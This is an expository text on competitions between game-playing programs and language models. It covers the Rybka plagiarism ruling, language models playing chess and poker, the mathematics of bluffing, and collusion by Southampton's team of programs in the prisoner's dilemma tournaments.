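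Zwanzger's gesture does not meet the definition of collusion, since neither account mentions any arrangement with Meyer-Kahlen, but it affected Fritz much as collusion would have. The moves would have been the same if Zwanzger had agreed to lose for money or if Jonny had failed to notice the repetition. Readers know what happened from Zwanzger's statements and the program's log, not from the record of the game.

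### The Rybka case

Rybka, by Vasik Rajlich, won the world championship every year from 2007 to 2010. In June 2011 the ICGA annulled those four titles and a shared second place from 2006, demanded the prize money back and banned Rajlich for life. The announcement, *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011), found him guilty of plagiarizing two other programs, Crafty and Fruit. Tournament Rule 2 required each program to be "the original work of the entering developers" and teams to name anyone whose game-playing code they had used. Rajlich had named nobody, and in an e-mail to Levy he denied that Rybka included such code, apart from what he called standard exceptions.

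Fabien Letouzey published the source code of his program Fruit in 2005, the same year it finished second in the championship. The first public test version of Rybka appeared that December, about six months after the code's release. In March 2011, fourteen programmers, including Meyer-Kahlen, Ban and Zwanzger, signed a letter asking the ICGA to investigate.

*Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the evidence. They are hardly neutral, since Levy is one of them. The investigators did not have Rybka's source code, so they analyzed its executable files, the files that run on a user's computer. They reported three main findings.

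- Nearly all of the evaluation function in the first public Rybka came from Fruit. For example, the two programs used identical formulas for the value of a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen on each square, and the same procedure for judging the safety of the king.
- An earlier version of Rybka contained hundreds of lines that appeared to come from Crafty, including obsolete code that Crafty's author had left in by accident.
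- Rybka's rating rose from about 2064 to 2919 in little more than a year, while established programs typically gained at most 50 to 100 points a year.

The Crafty evidence is the hardest to explain away, because someone writing independently would have no reason to reproduce another programmer's useless leftover code. The jump in rating is weaker evidence, because Rajlich could have improved his program quickly by studying Fruit's ideas, which was legitimate. He openly said that he had gone through Fruit's source code and taken "many things".

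Much of the dispute was about where borrowing ideas ends and copying begins. In an open letter about a different program, Strelka, Letouzey wrote that its code was not a verbatim copy of Fruit but a complete rewrite of Fruit's algorithms, similar to a translation. He said this went well beyond the normal borrowing of a few ideas. Rajlich had himself called Strelka a clone of Rybka. If both men were right, the first public Rybka was very close to a translation of Fruit, though Strelka's author could have drawn on both programs.

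Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London and a moderator of the Rybka forum, wrote the most extensive defense. Van den Herik and colleagues set out his objections in order to answer them. Riis argued that Rybka was original by any reasonable standard and had dominated computer chess for five years. The ICGA agreed that Rybka had been dominant but considered this irrelevant to whether Rajlich had disclosed his sources. Riis also complained that the accusers had made up their minds before Rajlich could respond. The ICGA replied that Levy had written to Rajlich six times between February and June 2011 and had invited him to join the panel. Riis also pointed out that fewer than half of the panel had voted for guilt. Of its 34 members, 16 had voted for guilt and none had voted against.

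His charge that many of the accusers were Rybka's competitors has more force. When the ICGA reassigned the titles, it gave the 2007 championship to Zappa, whose author had signed the letter of complaint, and the 2008 championship to Hiarcs. Ban's and Meyer-Kahlen's programs shared the 2009 title with a third. Two of the three people who ran the investigation were Harvey Williamson, a member of the Hiarcs team, and Robert Hyatt, who had written Crafty. Van den Herik and colleagues answer that sports authorities do not ignore a report of doping because it comes from a rival. That is a good reason to hear the complaint, but not to have interested parties run the inquiry. However, the evidence about the code does not depend on anyone's motives, and outsiders could check it.

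The case for annulling the later titles is weaker. In an interview published as ChessBase's *ICGA/Rybka controversy*, the ICGA acknowledged that it had not extensively analyzed the newer versions of Rybka. It reasoned that they would never have been allowed to compete if it had discovered the 2006 and 2007 violations in time. Levy's announcement, however, had accused Rajlich of breaking the rule in all five years. The ICGA's reasoning may justify a penalty, but it is not evidence that the champions of 2008 to 2010 contained copied code.

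Rajlich and a supporter, Chris Whittington, complained to the ethics commission of the world chess federation, FIDE, which decided the case in 2014 and delivered its ruling in 2015. Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015) quotes the commission's unanimous finding that the lifetime ban lacked "a clear statutory basis" and that Rajlich had not had sufficient procedural guarantees. The commission warned the ICGA and invited it to change its statutes. In another part of the ruling, which Williamson quoted in TalkChess' *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, the commission found no evidence that the ICGA's executive committee had acted with bias and dismissed that side of the complaint. Forum members on both sides of the case understood the commission to have left the disqualification alone because tournament rules were outside its powers, so the ruling did not clear Rajlich of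 copying.

If the ICGA's findings are correct, Rajlich deceived the organizers and his rivals about who had written the program, and won titles and money by doing so. That fits the definition of deception, but the false statement was on an entry form, and Rybka's play involved no deception. Its wins were evidence of its strength but didn't show how much of that strength came from Rajlich's own work. An earlier case shows how much concealment mattered to the penalty. In 2006 the ICGA excluded Lion++, another program it judged unoriginal, but did not ban its programmers, because they had credited Letouzey in the program's comments and had misunderstood where the rule required them to do so.

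### Language models play chess

When Kaggle opened its Game Arena in August 2025, the players were eight general language models, so nobody had to declare the authorship of a chess program. Each model received the position as text and could not use a chess engine or other tools. The organizers ran a three-day knockout for viewers, with commentary by leading chess players, and a separate round-robin to rank the models.

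OpenAI's o3 won the knockout without dropping a point. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* lists its results.

| Round | o3's opponent | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 4–0 |
| Semifinal | o4-mini | OpenAI | 4–0 |
| Final | Grok 4 | xAI | 4–0 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the other semifinalist. The remaining three models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek R1.

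Each pair of models played at least 40 matches in the all-play-all, though Google had announced more than a hundred. The bracket and the all-play-all table both placed o3 first and Grok 4 second, but the bracket suggested a wider gap between them. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives their estimated ratings on the human scale as 1686 and 1395. That 291-point difference gives o3 an expected score of about 84% against Grok 4. If there were no draws, o3 would win a four-game match 4–0 only about half the time. Someone who watched only o3's 4–0 win in the final could easily have concluded that Grok 4 had no chance in any game.

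A rating of 1686 is roughly that of a club player. TCEC requires an estimated rating of at least 3000 to enter. If the two scales are comparable, o3 would score about one point in 1,900 games against an engine rated 3000. When Google announced the contest, it wrote that specialized engines would beat every frontier model "without a doubt".

In the newer chess table by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, which uses a different zero point, o3 is third behind two Gemini 3 models. Neither of those models was in the original field, where o3 placed first, so its lower rank does not imply that it played worse.

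Unlike Stockfish, language models can make promises and tell lies, but they have no occasion to do either in chess. A model that would betray an ally at the first opportunity could therefore play the same moves and earn the same rating as one that never would.

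## Poker contests and the measurement of bluffing

Poker players, unlike chess players, have information their opponents lack and can profit by misrepresenting it. In Texas hold'em, the version used in the contests below, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet), or raise. If everyone else folds, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards. Before each hand, two players make forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so there is always something to win. Most of the contests use the no-limit form, in which players can bet everything they have in front of them.

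### Why bluffing pays

One example is the last round of betting between two players, a bettor and a caller, with 100 chips in the pot. The bettor can bet another 100 chips or check, which means betting nothing. The bettor holds either the best hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and knows which. The caller has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one.

Suppose a fraction *b* of the bets are bluffs. A caller who folds gets nothing from that point on. A caller who calls wins 200 chips against a bluff, the pot plus the bet, and loses 100 against a strong hand. The average result of calling is

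200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

This is zero when *b* is one third. The caller should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than that, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often.

Now suppose the caller calls a fraction *c* of the time. A bluff wins 100 chips when the caller folds and loses 100 when the caller calls, so its average result is

100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 100 − 200*c*

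This is zero when *c* is one half. The bettor should bluff with every worthless hand if the caller calls less often than that, and never bluff if the caller calls more often. In equilibrium, therefore, the caller calls half the time, and the bettor bets every strong hand and half of the worthless ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff.

| What the bettor does with worthless hands | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
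|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | Always fold | 50 chips |
| Bluffs half the time | Any | 75 chips |
| Always bluffs | Always call | 50 chips |

Against a caller who calls half the time, bluffs earn nothing on average. They are still worth making because they force the caller to call some bets made with strong hands. If the bet is *s* times the pot, bluffs should make up *s*/(1 + 2*s*) of the bets, and the caller should call 1/(1 + *s*) of the time. For a bet of half the pot, one bet in four should be a bluff, and the caller should call two bets in three.

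A program can follow the rule by checking its hand, drawing a random number and betting a worthless hand if the number is below one half. It doesn't need to model what the opponent believes, and an opponent who knows the exact rule can't exploit it. A well-timed bluff can therefore result from arithmetic, and is not in itself evidence that an agent understands another mind.

Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply to a given strategy. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) notes that an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability but gives up the extra profit available from opponents who play badly. In the example, never bluffing has an exploitability of 25 chips, because the bettor's average can fall from 75 to 50. But if the caller never folds, never bluffing earns an average of 100 chips, while the equilibrium strategy still earns 75.

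### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

From 2006 to 2018, researchers and hobbyists entered poker programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Littman and Zinkevich describe the first one in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. Five teams entered programs for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In the tournament for total winnings, each pair of programs played 40,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt every sequence of 1,000 hands twice, reversing the players' seats the second time so each program played both sides of the same deals.

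The University of Alberta's program, Hyperborean, came first. Among the programs behind it, BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot, forming a circle of the kind described earlier. The narrowest of these margins was more than six times its standard deviation, so the circle is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Gibson (2012), in *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI*, explains that the Alberta team built its programs using counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm in which a program plays a huge number of hands against itself. At each decision, the program compares its strategy with the alternatives and keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done. It then chooses the actions with the most regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. The program learns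 to bluff because, if it never bluffs, the regret total for bluffing grows as it misses pots that a bluff would have won.

Even the two-player game with fixed bets has about 10^18 states, too many for the team's computers, so the team grouped similar hands into "buckets" and solved the smaller game. During a match, Hyperborean only looked up the current situation in a finished table. The team had computed that table, including the bluffs, days earlier and without reference to the opponent.

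The competition had two ways of choosing a winner. Under the total bankroll rule, the program with the highest average winnings against the whole field won. Under the instant runoff rule, the organizers removed the program with the worst average, recalculated the averages without its games, and repeated this until one program was left. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) shows how much the choice could matter. These are the no-limit results, in small bets won per hand.

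| Program | Against all opponents | With Ballarat removed | Last two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | 1.378 | −0.618 | Out |
| BluffBot 3.0 | 1.023 | 0.251 | −0.109 |
| Hyperborean08 | 0.954 | 0.367 | 0.109 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | Out | Out |

Tartanian2-Beta lost to both BluffBot and Hyperborean but won more than twice as much from Ballarat as either of them did. It would have come first on total winnings, but the organizers used successive elimination for this event, so it came third and Hyperborean won. In the fixed-bet event that year, GS4-Beta finished first in winnings despite losing to each of the four programs ranked just below it, while a version of Hyperborean beat all eight opponents and came third.

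Successive elimination favors a program that is hard to beat, because weak opponents are soon dropped from the calculation. Ranking by total winnings favors one that takes as much as possible from the weakest players, even if it loses to the strongest. Gibson writes that the Alberta team modified its algorithm for events ranked by total winnings, to try to take more money from weaker players. At the 2012 competition, Hyperborean never lost a two-player no-limit match but came second to Little.Rock on total winnings. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, by a member of the Alberta team, attributes Little.Rock's win to the chips it took from some of the weaker entries.

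Trying to exploit opponents can also backfire when the field is strong. In the fixed-bet event for total winnings that year, the Alberta team entered a program that mixed several strategies according to how well each seemed to be doing. It came fourth, and the team concluded that its ordinary near-equilibrium strategy would have done better against many opponents. Slumbot won under both rules. It was a near-equilibrium program that the hobbyist Eric Jackson had computed over four months on low-end machines.

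*2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) includes the clearest case of a program that was good at beating weak players. PokerBot5 came second on total winnings with 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands, only 0.3 behind the winner, Intermission. Under the elimination rule it finished fifth, losing 20.9 big blinds per 100 hands against the programs rated above it. Waugh reported only about 65% confidence that Intermission was really ahead on total winnings, and said that settling the question would cost too much.

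### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

After the competition ended in 2018, researchers could still test programs against Slumbot, its last champion. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against a stronger opponent, GTO Wizard AI, made by a company that sells poker training. The program approximates a Nash equilibrium (GTO stands for "game theory optimal") and beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5. Beating Slumbot does not prove that the program has almost no weaknesses, and the full game is far too large for anyone to check directly. But if the program is close to equilibrium, the size of a model's losses against it roughly measures how serious the model's mistakes are, since perfect play would at least break even.

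Each model played 5,000 two-player hands in March 2026, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. It received the state of the game as text, had no calculator or other tools, and had to give a short reason for each action. The prompt told it to maximize its expected winnings and explained that its opponent was trying to approximate an equilibrium.

Five thousand hands would normally be too few to separate skill from luck, so the benchmark corrects for luck with a method called AIVAT. Suppose both players have bet all their chips, the pot holds 400, and the agent has a one-in-four chance of winning it when the last card comes. On average, the agent would collect 100 chips. If it wins, AIVAT subtracts 300 from its score, and if it loses, AIVAT adds 100. These corrections average out to zero over all the possible cards, so they remove luck without favoring either player.

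AIVAT makes similar corrections throughout the hand, using estimates of what each position is worth. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but they don't bias the result. Since the evaluators know GTO Wizard AI's strategy, they can also correct for that AI's random choices and average over the hands it might have held. According to Provost and colleagues, AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so 5,000 hands are as informative as 50,000 would be without it.

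Every model lost after the correction. The second column of figures gives the standard error, and the 95% margin is about twice as large.

| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
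| Folds every hand | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 |

The correction turned two profits into losses. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 29 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21. Anyone who looked only at the chips would have reported that both language models had beaten one of the strongest poker programs in the world.

A player that folds every hand is a useful baseline because it loses little more than its blinds. Grok 4 did no better than this baseline, within the margin of error, and GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand.

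Some of the losses came from misread cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, which made a flush seem more likely than it was. Older models made stranger errors. GPT-4 described a board with three fives as having five of them and predicted that the hand would probably be a draw.

The models also mixed their actions too little. A player following an equilibrium strategy often plays the same hand in different ways so that a bet does not reveal it. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with the very best hands and called with almost all the rest. An observant opponent could fold whenever GPT-5.3 raised again and lose very little. Provost and colleagues suggest that the models look for the best action for the hand they hold without considering the range of hands that action could represent.

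*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested later models against the same program in April and May 2026. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3 is well within the margin of error, but models have improved sharply since GPT-4, and newer ones may well do better. According to GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model has won.

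Li and colleagues also built a harness that does much of the analysis for the model. Before each decision, ordinary software classifies the hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then selects advice written by human experts and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. This help cut GPT-5.5's loss from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The software also lost 13.2 when it played without a language model and always took the first action on its list.

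The combination was therefore better than either part. But the advice covers when to bluff and with which hands, so bluffs made in this harness are partly the experts' work. Li and colleagues also point out that the harnessed models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. That comparison is indirect, since they did not play Slumbot themselves.

### Language models against one another

In October 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em against each other for five days at PokerBattle.ai. All nine played at four tables at once, according to Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*. Blinds were $10 and $20, and each model had $100,000 in play money and took $2,000 of it to each table. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives the leaders' results after each had played 3,799 hands.

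| Model | Developer | Profit | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | $36,691 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | $33,641 | 44.3 |
| Grok | xAI | $28,796 | 37.9 |

The gap between first and second was $3,050, or about 152 big blinds, which comes to 4 big blinds per 100 hands. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much results vary by chance. In Provost and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3's result had a standard error of 3.0 after 5,000 hands, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 big blinds per 100 hands. AIVAT had reduced the standard deviation threefold, so without it the figure would be about 64. Over 3,799 hands, each player's result would then have a standard error of about 10, and the difference between two players would have a 95% margin of error of about 29, compared with the observed gap of 4.

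A gap of 4 big blinds is far too small to show that o3 was the better player. The figure of 29 is rough, because the tables had nine players and smaller stacks, but the same calculation from Claude Opus 4.6's results gives a wider margin of about 42. On the lower estimate, reliably ranking two players 4 big blinds apart would take nearly 200,000 hands each. At the price Provost and colleagues paid to run GPT-5.4, that would cost about $77,000 per model.

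The result does suggest that o3 was better than the average player at the table, since its win rate of 48 was well outside the margin for one player. That rate would be extraordinary for a human professional, but here it mainly reflects how badly some of the opponents played. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, slightly more than the top three models won between them.

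Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) used repeated deals to control for luck. Ten models first played 10,000 hands at ten-seat tables, with ten sets of cards and ten seating arrangements for each set. This extends the seat-swapping of the 2006 competition to a larger table. But a model that came first in one seating went out early in another, and when the seating was fixed, a model's chip count varied widely between sets of cards. After more games, with 17 models in all, GPT-5.2 ranked first, and GPT-5.1 ranked seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5.

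GPT-5.2 also led the all-play-all leaderboard for Kaggle's two-player no-limit contest, which opened in February 2026. *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026) quotes the title of an interview by the poker player Liv Boeree, which gives the total as 900,000 hands. If all of these were leaderboard games spread evenly over the ten models, each pair played 20,000 hands and each model played 180,000, about 47 times as many as in PokerBattle.ai. A sample that large can rank the models much more reliably, but only relative to one another.

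Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* had language models write poker programs, which then played at six-seat tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. The higher-ranked models generally wrote balanced or aggressive programs, and the lower-ranked ones wrote more defensive ones. Any bluffing was decided before play began, as it was in Hyperborean's strategy table.

### Beating a table and playing soundly

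Grok 4's results show that a model can win money from other models without playing soundly. Its large wins over weak opponents put it third in Kaggle's contest, but it lost about as much to GTO Wizard AI as a player who folds every hand would. Differences in prompts and settings may explain some of the contrast. The results are still compatible, because a player's profit depends heavily on its opponents' mistakes, while its losses to a near-equilibrium program depend on its own mistakes.

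*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found the same pattern with older models in simpler forms of poker. A program that computes equilibrium strategies beat all the language models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. However, some of the larger models played about evenly with, or beat, programs that had learned to play without reaching an equilibrium.

Sound play is also harder to define at a table of nine. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even over time if the players take turns in each seat. That guarantee fails with three or more players, because two opponents can play in ways that hurt a third, even unintentionally. Gibson notes that counterfactual regret minimization is also no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. The o3 result therefore can't be used to measure how close o3 was to correct play, and Provost and colleagues did not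 test that model.

Neither kind of score measures bluffing directly. In the earlier example, where the caller calls half the time, bluffing and giving up both earn zero on average, so a bettor who never bluffs would score as well as one who bluffs at the correct rate. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limit, distinguishing between choosing an action that loses value even against an equilibrium opponent and choosing a reasonable action too often or too rarely. Their program does not adapt to its opponent, so its results reveal only the first kind of mistake. A model could score poorly for reasons unrelated to bluffing, or score well while bluffing so rarely that any attentive opponent would stop calling its bets.

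Measures of playing style come closer to measuring bluffing, but they count bluffs and honest bets together. Vals AI measured how often each model bet or raised after the first shared cards appeared. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most aggressive, betting or raising in 57.2% of its decisions. A player can reach that figure by bluffing often or by playing strong hands forcefully. Vals AI also found that models with very different styles finished near the top, so a model's rank is weak evidence of how much it bluffs.

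Researchers can identify bets on weak hands from a record of every player's cards, but these bets are hard to interpret because a model may have misread its hand. TechRadar reports that the models in PokerBattle.ai often bluffed for this reason rather than as clever deception. A model can also mistake a strong hand for a weak one. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen that had missed completely. If it had bet, it would have been bluffing by its own account, despite holding a strong hand.

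A better test would collect a model's last-round bets of a given size, exclude the hands it misread, and compare the share of bluffs with the equilibrium share, which is one in three for a pot-sized bet in the simple case. The test would be more informative if it also varied the opponent. In the example, if the caller calls only 40% of the time, each bluff gains 20 chips on average, and the bettor should bluff with every worthless hand. A model that bluffed more against such a caller, and less against one who rarely folded, would be responding to how its opponent plays. A program could do the same by counting folds, so this would not require much insight into the opponent's mind.

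## Repeated games: cooperation, and teams that collude

Two poker players alone at a table have no reason to help each other, since each wins only what the other loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, and when the game is repeated, each can punish the other for defecting. Tournaments of repeated games can therefore test whether agents keep cooperating when they could gain by defecting. In some of these tournaments, agents also rose in the rankings because another agent helped them to everyone else's disadvantage.

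### When cooperation pays

With Axelrod's payoffs, each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the match continues after each round with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

Suppose also that the opponent never forgives. It plays a strategy called Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. A player who always cooperates with it can expect a total of

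3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects in the first round gets 5, and then does best to go on defecting for 1 point a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Defecting later doesn't change the answer, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same after every round.

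| Chance of another round | Total from always cooperating | Total from defecting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |

A more forgiving opponent is easier to exploit. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

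Even a high δ does not guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium however long the match is likely to last, because neither would gain by cooperating alone. The argument for cooperating also fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can lose anything by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A random ending avoids this problem because the players don't know in advance which round will be the last.

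### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's first tournament had fourteen entries, most of them from academics who studied games, and he added a program that moved at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won and was the shortest program. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries for a second tournament, in which matches ended at random. He received 62 entries from people who knew what had won the first time, and tit-for-tat won again.

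Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it can never be ahead in a match and can finish up to 5 points behind. But it earned close to 3 points a round with many different opponents, while more aggressive programs set off long runs of mutual defection with one another. Axelrod credited its success to four qualities: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated at once, it forgave at once, and its behavior was easy to recognize.

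The scoring rule mattered as much as these qualities. Axelrod ranked programs by total points. If he had ranked them by matches won, tit-for-tat would have won none, and a program that always defects would never have lost a match.

The result also depended on which other programs entered. In the next table, each program plays 200 rounds against every other program. The field has one program that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one or more copies of tit-for-tat.

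| Copies of tit-for-tat in the field | Tit-for-tat (each copy) | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 799 | 600 | 1,204 |
| 2 | 1,399 | 1,200 | 1,408 |
| 3 | 1,999 | 1,800 | 1,612 |

A program that always defects wins until there are enough reciprocating programs to reward one another. Axelrod's first tournament had plenty of these, since its top eight programs all avoided defecting first. He also found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won that tournament, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second.

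Later researchers have used computers to search for better strategies. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained programs against a collection of more than 170 opponents, including the classic strategies. All the trained programs won standard tournaments against that collection, which shows that tit-for-tat is not the best strategy against every set of opponents. However, the programs had practiced against the opponents they later faced, and they might do worse against new ones.

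Tit-for-tat also copes badly with noise, which means that a program sometimes plays a different move from the one it chose. If two tit-for-tat programs are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. Over a long match with rare errors, they average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Researchers soon introduced strategies that handled noise better, according to the survey *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020).

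### The team from Southampton

Researchers recreated Axelrod's tournaments to mark twenty years since his book about them. The new contests took place in July 2004 and April 2005, according to the organizers' volume, *The iterated prisoners’ dilemma*. The organizers added noise and allowed a team to submit many programs. A team from the University of Southampton took advantage of this second change in 2004.

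*New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a news report from the time, gives a total of 223 entries, 60 of them from Southampton. (The 2020 survey gives a total of 233.) Southampton's 60 programs were slight variations on one design.

1. Each program opened with a known series of five to ten moves.
2. If the opponent played the matching series, both programs knew that they were teammates. One then took the role of master and the other the role of slave, and the slave sacrificed itself so that the master could win repeatedly.
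3. If the opponent did not match, the program defected from then on to hold down the outsider's score.

Five moves allow 32 different sequences and ten allow 1,024, so an outsider would seldom give the right signal by chance. But noise could garble the signal between teammates. The team's own account, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), reports that the programs could recognize one another and coordinate despite the noise.

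Southampton took the top three places. The team also had "a load of utter failures at the bottom of the table", according to a news report quoted in the forum thread *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004).

Rough arithmetic explains the result. Suppose three of the 60 programs were masters and 57 were servants, and that a master did as well against outsiders as an ordinary cooperative program. Ignoring noise and the opening moves, the master gets 5 points a round from each servant instead of the 3 it would get from cooperating. With 222 opponents, this adds about 0.5 to its average score per round. An outsider gets about 1 point a round instead of 3 from each of the 60 Southampton programs, which lowers its average by about 0.5. The resulting gap is roughly 1 point a round, which is large in a contest where steady cooperation earns 3.

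The scheme did not raise the team's total score, because a master and a servant together earn 5 points in each round, while two cooperating programs earn 6. If the organizers had ranked teams by the average score of their entries, Southampton would probably have done badly. *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004) described the result on the blog Crooked Timber, where the first commenter, John Quiggin, questioned whether the entries had really "won".

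The scheme fits the definition of collusion used here, because the programs were nominally rivals and coordinated to benefit a few of their own at the expense of other entrants. The University of Southampton (2004) itself described the winning solution as one "that allows computer agents to collude". But the rules allowed multiple entries and the team explained openly what it had done, so the scheme could also be seen as legitimate team play. Another entrant submitted groups of the same kind to the anniversary contests, including one called CosaNostra, in which a "godfather" program profited from the behavior of the other members.

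A ranking of individual programs assumes that they compete independently, and Southampton's did not. The organizers could have dealt with this by accepting one entry per team. Critics objected that the scheme violated the spirit of the game, because the two prisoners in the original story cannot communicate. That objection is weaker, since players in any repeated game can communicate through their moves, as tit-for-tat does whenever it answers a defection with a defection. Southampton's programs differed in that their authors had agreed beforehand on what the moves meant.

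The contest provides little evidence of how cooperation arises between agents that pursue their own interests, because a servant that accepts 0 points round after round is not designed to raise its own score. The Southampton team wanted a high place in the table and could get it by sacrificing most of its entries.

A single program could also do well by identifying its opponent's strategy. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) notes that a program called APavlov won one of the 2005 competitions using a set of rules to do this.

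### Three sellers on a circle

The same people wrote all of Southampton's programs and arranged the alliance in advance. The Lemonade Stand Game tested whether programs written by separate teams could form an alliance during play, without exchanging messages. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the first two contests, held in December 2009 and November 2010 with nine teams each.

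Three sellers set up stands around an island with twelve spots, arranged like the hours on a clock. They choose their spots simultaneously each day for 100 days, and customers go to the nearest stand. Each seller's payoff is the distance to the next seller clockwise plus the distance to the next seller counterclockwise, and the three payoffs always total 24. With sellers at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock, the payoffs are 8, 7 and 9. If two sellers share a spot, they get 6 each and the third gets 12, and if all three share one, each gets 8.

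Suppose two sellers stand opposite each other, at 12 and 6 o'clock. A third seller at 3 o'clock is 3 spots from each and earns 6. At 1 o'clock, the distances are 1 and 5, which also add up to 6. The third seller earns 6 at every spot on the island, so moving can't help. The other two share the remaining 18, or 9 each on average if the third seller moves around at random. Neither of them can gain by moving alone either, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium.

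With three players, there is room for cooperation even when the total payoff is constant, because two can gain together while the third loses. But the players can't talk, so it is hard for two of them to pair up and agree on where to stand. The game has many equilibria, and a program that plays its part in one does poorly if the others are playing a different one. Before the first contest, Zinkevich ran trials in which a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated ones, and he told the competitors about it. Staying in one place made the program predictable, so others could easily stand opposite it.

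The winner of the first contest, a joint entry from Southampton and Imperial College London, built on this idea. In *EA2*, Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues explain that their program measured how closely each opponent resembled one of two simple types. A "stick" player stays put, and a "follow" player moves to the spot opposite where another player stood the day before. The team calculated these average daily payoffs for three simple strategies.

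| The two opponents | Stick | Follow | Move at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sticks, one moves at random | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| One follows, one moves at random | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Both stick | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Both follow | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| One sticks, one follows | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |

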